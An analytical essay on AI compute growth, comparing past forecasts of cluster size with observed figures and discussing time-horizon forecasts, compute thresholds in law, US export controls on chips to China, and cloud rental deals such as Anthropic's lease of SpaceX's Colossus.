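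Heavy demand could also raise production if developers pay enough for chips to justify building more factories. The stock may then grow faster than 2.6 times a year, but this would take time because of the waits described above, and it would only postpone the problem of cost.

A developer could also shift its own chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, so shifting all of it to research could roughly double its research compute, but only once, and OpenAI would lose most of its revenue.

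Progress would continue after the headroom ran out. Epoch AI points out that the stock of compute would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, chips would keep improving, and companies can train better models with the compute they have. OpenAI already expects slightly slower growth. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2025, compared with about three a year before.

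### Three forecasts against the record

Aschenbrenner and Dean expected very fast growth. Pilz and colleagues extended the trends in their data without forecasting demand in detail. The table compares each prediction with the best estimates for 2025 and 2026.

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1.48 million H100e |
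| | Its power | 1 GW | 1.25 GW of IT power |
| | Its cost | tens of billions of dollars | about $47 billion |
| | World AI investment, 2026 | about $500 billion | $720–740 billion planned by four companies |
| Dean, April 2025 | World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| | World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 39 million by September (projected) |
| | Power of AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 GW | over 20 GW |
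| | Leading developer's compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Largest site, June 2026 | 500,000 H100e | 1.11 million H100e |
| | Its chips | 300,000 | 440,000 |
| | Its power | 600 MW | 946 MW of IT power |
| | Its hardware cost | $14 billion | about $24 billion |

Some of these rows compare slightly different things. Aschenbrenner's clusters are for training one model, whereas several companies share Colossus 2. His investment figure covers only AI, but the four companies' spending includes warehouses and satellites. Dean's power figure is for whole data centres, so the observed figure is twice the rated power of the chips sold. It also includes some chips that weren't yet running.

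Pilz and colleagues also calculate H100-equivalents differently from Dean, using 16-bit speeds in their extrapolation rather than total processing performance. This makes little difference for the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, because their speed relative to an H100 is about the same at 16 bits as at 8.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of the largest cluster was fairly accurate. He predicted one with about 100,000 H100e and 100 MW for 2024, and Colossus 1 reached that many H100e in September 2024, with 139 MW. His revenue forecast was less accurate. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might reach an annual rate of $100 billion in AI revenue by mid-2026, but Microsoft reported a rate of $37 billion that spring.

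Dean's forecasts were close on almost everything that can be checked, partly because two errors offset each other. He put the world stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's later figures imply about 7 million. He also expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 in 2025, but it tripled, which brought the real figure above his.

Dean also expected the leading developer to take in $45 billion in 2026. He used OpenAI as his example, but Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months and should pass $45 billion for the year. None of this confirms the rest of AI 2027, in which AI systems take over much of AI research during 2027. Dean called his estimates of how a developer would use its compute a best guess.

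Pilz and colleagues' forecast was too cautious. For June 2027, they predicted a system with 1 million H100 equivalents and 500,000 chips, drawing 1 GW and costing $25 billion. Colossus 2 almost exactly matched those figures a year earlier, in June 2026. The trend behind their forecast included government machines, and they noted that company-owned systems had grown faster.

### What the forecasts imply for 2028 and 2030

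The forecasts differ much more in later years.

| Largest cluster or site | Aschenbrenner | Pilz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 million H100e, 10 GW, hundreds of billions of dollars | 3 million H100e, 2 GW, $50 billion |
| 2030 | 100 million H100e, 100 GW, over $1 trillion | 20 million H100e, 9 GW, $200 billion |

Pilz and colleagues' cost estimates cover only hardware. They expected the building to add about $90 billion to the cost in 2030. The 2 million chips they expected at that site would be between 1% and 27% of the world's output that year, depending on how fast production grows.

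Construction plans are closer to the lower forecast for 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest site by the start of 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e. That would be growth of about 2.2 times a year from Colossus 2 in mid-2026, well below the recent rate of 3.3. Companies may still announce or expand other sites, and Colossus 2 is already ahead of its schedule. But a 10 GW site would need more than four times the power planned for the largest campus that Epoch AI tracks, and there is little time to build one by 2028.

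Aschenbrenner's power figures look too high even if his computing figures prove right. He assumed that every H100-equivalent (H100e) would need about one kilowatt throughout the decade. Colossus 2 needs only 0.85 kilowatts of IT power for each one, and this would fall to 0.45 by 2030 if the trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continues. At that efficiency, a single cluster of 100 million H100e would still need 45 GW.

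Under Pilz and colleagues' trends, the largest training runs could last 16 months by 2030 if they continue to get 1.4 times longer each year. A model's design might be out of date by the time such a run ended. If runs stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow faster for training compute to keep growing at the same rate.

### How compute enters forecasts of AI capability

People who forecast AI progress often assume that compute will keep growing at its past rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen if that growth slowed. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the time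 horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

The model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, A is how efficiently the algorithms use that compute, and E is the compute spent on experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms together. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers can run more experiments. β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ for how much extra experiments help.

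If E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, which gives:

Growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are continuous growth rates, so slowing from quadrupling each year to doubling each year counts as halving.

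Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45 and λ/β is about 0.95. Multiplying γ by (1 + λ/β) gives about 0.88, so time horizons grow slightly more slowly than compute. The next table applies this ratio to different growth rates of a developer's research compute.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Time for the horizon to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | about 7 months | OpenAI's recent growth |
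| 2.6 times | about 10 months | Growth of the world stock to mid-2026 |
| 1.7 times | about 18 months | Dean's chip limits after 2027 |

### How strong is the evidence?

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The researchers inferred most of the models' time horizons from other benchmarks. When they plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to straight lines with similar slopes. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for models that had used their compute inefficiently.

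The result rests on two families of models, which is a small sample, and the lines flattened a little at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive. Their method also implies that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by about 3.5 each year, with a 95% range of about 2 to 37.

The most disputed assumption is that only compute limits research on algorithms. This rules out a case in which AI systems do the research and find better algorithms without more chips. Including human researchers changes the result very little. If compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. A large supply of capable AI researchers could change the result much more.

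*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes how limits on compute may slow progress around 2030, while AI systems that automate research may speed it up. It therefore advises against extending the time-horizon trend much past tasks that take a month of work. The longest delays in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast begin at about that task length.

### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, which roughly follow the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. They forecast that an AI system will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggests. They expect an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

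A slowdown in growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2030, while one due in 2032 arrives in 2036.

The results depend heavily on the flattening at the top of the charts. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grew, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven, so the direction of the forecast is easier to defend than its dates.

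Progress in 2026 can't confirm the forecast, because the slowdown it describes hasn't started. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to grow about fourfold. Under those conditions, the model and a simple extension of the trend both predict that time horizons will keep rising quickly.

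A better test would compare developers whose research compute grows at different rates. Anthropic's total compute grew almost sixfold in 2025 and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. If their research compute grew at the same rates, the model predicts that Anthropic's time horizon would double about every five months and OpenAI's about every six. Such a small difference would be hard to detect, and developers don't regularly publish their research compute. If the world stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year, OpenAI and Anthropic could run out of room to grow faster than the stock by about 2029. The resulting slowdown would give a much clearer test.

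## Does control of compute give control of AI capability?

Whoever controls a large share of AI compute can influence who trains the most capable models first. That influence fades because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The company that owns the chips, the company that uses them and the governments with authority over either also share that influence.

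### Why governments regulate chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that a government can stop at a border. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Regulators can count chips and FLOP, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

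A government could use these features to see who is building advanced AI, steer chips towards uses it favours and enforce its rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, required reports of large training runs, and hardware that a regulator could restrict remotely. They warn that some of these ideas need much more research, and that such powers could threaten privacy or concentrate control.

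Later evidence supports most of this, but counting compute has proved harder than they suggest. Satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site don't show which chips are inside, and the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power is more than five times the lower end. A regulator that could demand company records could count legal purchases more accurately, but it couldn't rely on smugglers' reports.

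### Do the best models need the most compute?

Controlling chips affects capability only if capability depends on compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and divided each result into four parts:

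Performance = training compute + methods shared across the field + the developer's own methods + everything specific to that model

A study of 809 models measured performance as the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times more compute multiplied those odds by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute explained only about a third of the differences in performance across all the models, but 80–90% of the performance of the highest-scoring ones.

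The 80–90% figure is probably too high. It relies on an estimate that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that would have taken OpenAI's whole end-2024 fleet more than ten months. But even a 100-fold rise would far exceed the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to shared methods, so compute is probably still the largest factor.

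A developer needs a large fleet to compete with the leading AI companies, but among companies that already have one, more compute doesn't reliably mean better models. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, and DeepMind probably had more than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in coding agents. Meta's AI division had about a million H100e and was still trying to catch up.

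### Training thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough sign of which models need oversight, because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

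California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California counts compute used for later fine-tuning toward the threshold, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs the chips' owner about $90 million, and one of 10^25 FLOP about $9 million, by the cost method used earlier for training runs. Most universities and small companies therefore stay below both thresholds.

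A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.8 each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. Cheaper hardware also brings more developers above the threshold. Raising the threshold would spare smaller developers but also exempt more of the models that lawmakers originally worried about.

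Training thresholds also don't count the compute that users use to run a model after training. A model can often give better answers if it works on a problem for longer or makes several attempts, so two models with the same training compute can perform very differently in use.

### What export controls have done to China's supply

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

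Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for exporting H200 chips to China. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. An independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and they faced a 25% tariff when they entered the country on their way to China. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

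Few of the chips reached their buyers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. At the prices used earlier to estimate Nvidia's sales, that is about 80,000–110,000 chips. About 600,000 more H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors, hadn't let them in. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that China has 4.8 million H100e, and these H200s would add about an eighth to that.

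On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. The US government still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

A day earlier, Washington had announced its new limits on chips for overseas data centres with Chinese tenants, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the limits could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

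At recent GB300 prices, that sum would buy roughly 2–3 million H100e, including networking, or about twice what Chinese companies were renting abroad in November. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue because other customers are waiting for its chips. If Nvidia is right, the rules will change who gets the chips without reducing how many exist.

China now has only 10–12% of the world's AI compute. American controls and Beijing's refusal of the H200 each explain part of that shortage. No one knows how much Chinese companies would have bought in an open market.

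### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

Chinese models trail American ones by less time than the gap in compute alone would suggest. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, and leading developers have roughly quadrupled theirs each year. A developer with a seventh of the leader's compute therefore has about as much as the leader had 17 months earlier. Chinese developers may have made up the difference by using more efficient methods, learning from American models or devoting more of their chips to training. The comparison is crude, though, because national totals don't show how much compute the best laboratory in each country has.

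Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay as often less than a year, and Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag and that of Chinese models partly measure the same thing.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can use the model without paying to train it, and no government can recall the parameters. But someone has to train the model first. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model that took about twice as much compute as GPT-4. If the few companies that can afford such training runs stopped publishing their models, open-weight models would probably fall further behind closed ones.

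A country with more chips can run more copies of its AI models, even if its rival's models are equally good. The United States could run about seven times as many AI agents as China if both countries' chips served agents equally well per H100-equivalent, and more if newer American chips served them better. Compute controls may therefore continue to limit how much work a rival's AI can do after they stop limiting how capable its best model is.

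### The same capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capability can spread widely while the biggest spenders stay ahead. They write a model's performance as:

Performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Cheaper hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

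These improvements make any given level of performance cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvements also let every developer get more performance from the same budget, which is the performance effect. A small developer can now afford performance that only the leader could reach before, while the leader uses its larger budget to reach higher performance.

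If this is right, dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in models from the companies that invest the most. Governments can watch those few companies closely and use the time before the capability spreads to prepare defences. The leader's advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now adds little.

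Mertens and colleagues measured the access effect in language models. They looked for the smallest training run with which a major developer reached a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. The compute required fell 50-fold in about two years from January 2023, from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

Methods that spread across the field made each unit of compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. This is a gain of about 3.5 times a year, the same as Whitfill and colleagues' much less certain estimate. Developers' own methods also made a large difference. Microsoft, which had trained many small models, used compute about 60 times as effectively as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as effectively.

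A score of 15% is a low threshold, and the sample ends in March 2025. The 50-fold fall therefore doesn't show that a leading capability of 2026 will be 50 times cheaper in 2028. Developers can also train small models on the outputs of large ones, so a cheap model may depend on another developer's expensive training run.

### Does extra compute bring shrinking returns?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect the leaders' advantage itself to shrink. They start from a scaling law that relates training compute, C, to loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

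L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute reduces only the first term. The 1.7 is the loss that remains however large the model gets.

In a hypothetical comparison, a small developer always spends $1,000 on a training run, while a large one starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. For both, better hardware increases the compute a dollar buys 1.4-fold a year, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one.

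The table applies these assumptions. The part of the loss that compute can reduce starts at 100. The last column compares the two developers' time horizons, using Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%.

| Years | Large developer's spending on a run | Small developer's reducible loss | Large developer's reducible loss | Gap in loss | Large developer's time horizon, as a multiple of the small one's |
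|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 53 | 29 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 12 | 2 | 10 | 310 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 5,400 |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though one developer is spending vastly more. But the gap in time horizon keeps growing.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, who include all three authors of the earlier paper, set out when each result applies. Let P(C) be performance with compute C. They call a measure "meek" if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀:

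P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

On a meek measure, the slower developer eventually catches up. Any measure with an upper limit, such as an exam score, is meek. A measure with no limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), assuming its growth is reasonably regular. That is extremely slow, so the leader keeps an advantage on most measures without a limit.

Closely related measures of the same skill can lead to opposite conclusions. If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it will complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. Cutting the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps. A programmer who checks the model's work every few steps will hardly notice the improvement, but one who wants to leave it alone all day will value it highly.

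This simple model probably understates how much compute helps with long tasks. Under the scaling law, halving the failure rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so doubling the length of task a model can complete would also take about 90 times as much. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that less than five times as much is enough.

Score ceilings also weaken some claims that progress is stalling. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates that ten times more compute adds only 1–2 percentage points to leading models' MMLU-Pro scores. But its curve levels off near 95%, which leaves those models little room to improve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the same tenfold increase adds 19 points to a score of 50% but only 5 to a score of 90%.

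Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. The best models priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, the gap seemed steady or growing.

How useful export controls are depends largely on what a government wants to prevent. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a weapon, controls only delay a restricted country or a small group from getting such a model. A lasting lead in compute matters more in contests that the stronger side wins, such as those between automated hackers and automated defenders. Fogelson and colleagues expect AI to be concentrated in some fields and widespread in others.

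### Colossus 1, rented to a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which has a competing AI laboratory. SpaceX had rushed to build the sites for that laboratory, but Elon Musk said the company ended up not needing all of their capacity (*SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*). Anthropic was short of compute for its growing number of customers. Tom Brown, its compute chief, wrote that it would use Colossus for inference (*Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*, 2026).

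Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. The fee was lower in May and June 2026, while the capacity came online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

When the deal was announced, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100e. If the full $15 billion a year paid for that site alone, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour. With Epoch AI's more detailed count of 276,000, it would be about $6.20. The real price must be lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

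A later SpaceX deal gives a rough idea of how much lower. According to Epoch AI, Google was to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At the same rate, Anthropic's payments would cover about 380,000 H100e, equal to all of Colossus 1 plus roughly 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2.

Both prices look high. Google's is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the rent of a single B200 in October. Customers may have paid extra because few other owners could supply so many chips at once.

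The 90-day clause gives SpaceX some power over Anthropic, a competitor. Colossus 1 alone has nearly a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and Anthropic would struggle to replace it in three months during a shortage. But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, whose payments of $15 billion a year could nearly double SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion (Hawkins, 2026). If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could threaten to leave and ask for a lower price.

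SpaceX rented chips to Anthropic, which had more use for them. This earned SpaceX income and helped a rival serve more customers. SpaceX still had around 1.1 million H100e for its own AI work in mid-2026, before the Google rental began.

### What cloud partnerships give each side

Many of the companies that supply compute to OpenAI and Anthropic also invest in them, sell their models or compete with them. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers received investment and access to compute, sometimes at a discount. The cloud companies received shares in the developers, part of the developers' revenue and certain rights to exclusivity or consultation. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

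The FTC's staff warned that these terms could make it expensive for developers to change suppliers. They could also give the cloud companies technical and commercial information that competitors couldn't get.

The partnerships divide revenue differently. When customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and pays for the compute. It reportedly gives the cloud company about half of the gross profit, which came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft paid for the compute behind its own sales of OpenAI's models. It also gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue from those sales until the companies renegotiated in April 2026.

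OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced their dependence on any one partner. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon as suppliers, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Having more suppliers strengthens their position when they renew contracts, although moving a model between Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium takes engineering work. The cloud companies still decide who gets new capacity first, which matters most during a shortage.

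### Who controls the chips in a country?

Governments face a similar problem when foreign companies build data centres on their territory. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu (2025) study compute sovereignty by asking where the chips are, which country's companies own them and which country's companies designed them.

Each answer can give a different government power over the same site. The host country can inspect a data centre, tax it or cut off its electricity. The owner's home government can put legal pressure on the company that runs it. The chip designer's government can block sales of new chips. Colossus 1 is American by all three tests and Horinger is Chinese, while authority over Oracle's Batam site is divided between Indonesia and the United States.

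The November export rules show how far the chip designer's government can reach. Under them, the US government decides whether data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia can buy more American chips to serve Chinese tenants. Its power is greatest before delivery. Once the chips are installed, the host country has physical control, and the US government has to pressure the owner or threaten to withhold the next generation of chips.

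China has refused H200s, accepting less compute now to build up its own suppliers. That could free it from American export decisions, but Huawei's chips need much more electricity than Nvidia's. Most other countries could not make the same choice because they have no domestic chip designer of comparable size.

A country without a chip industry can invite a foreign cloud company to build data centers there, which adds capacity but lets the company decide who uses it. The country can also buy its own chips and run open-weight models on them. A public cluster of this kind could keep essential services running if a foreign developer withdrew its models. But the chips will need replacing after perhaps five or six years, and the chip designer's government will then have to approve the sale of new ones.
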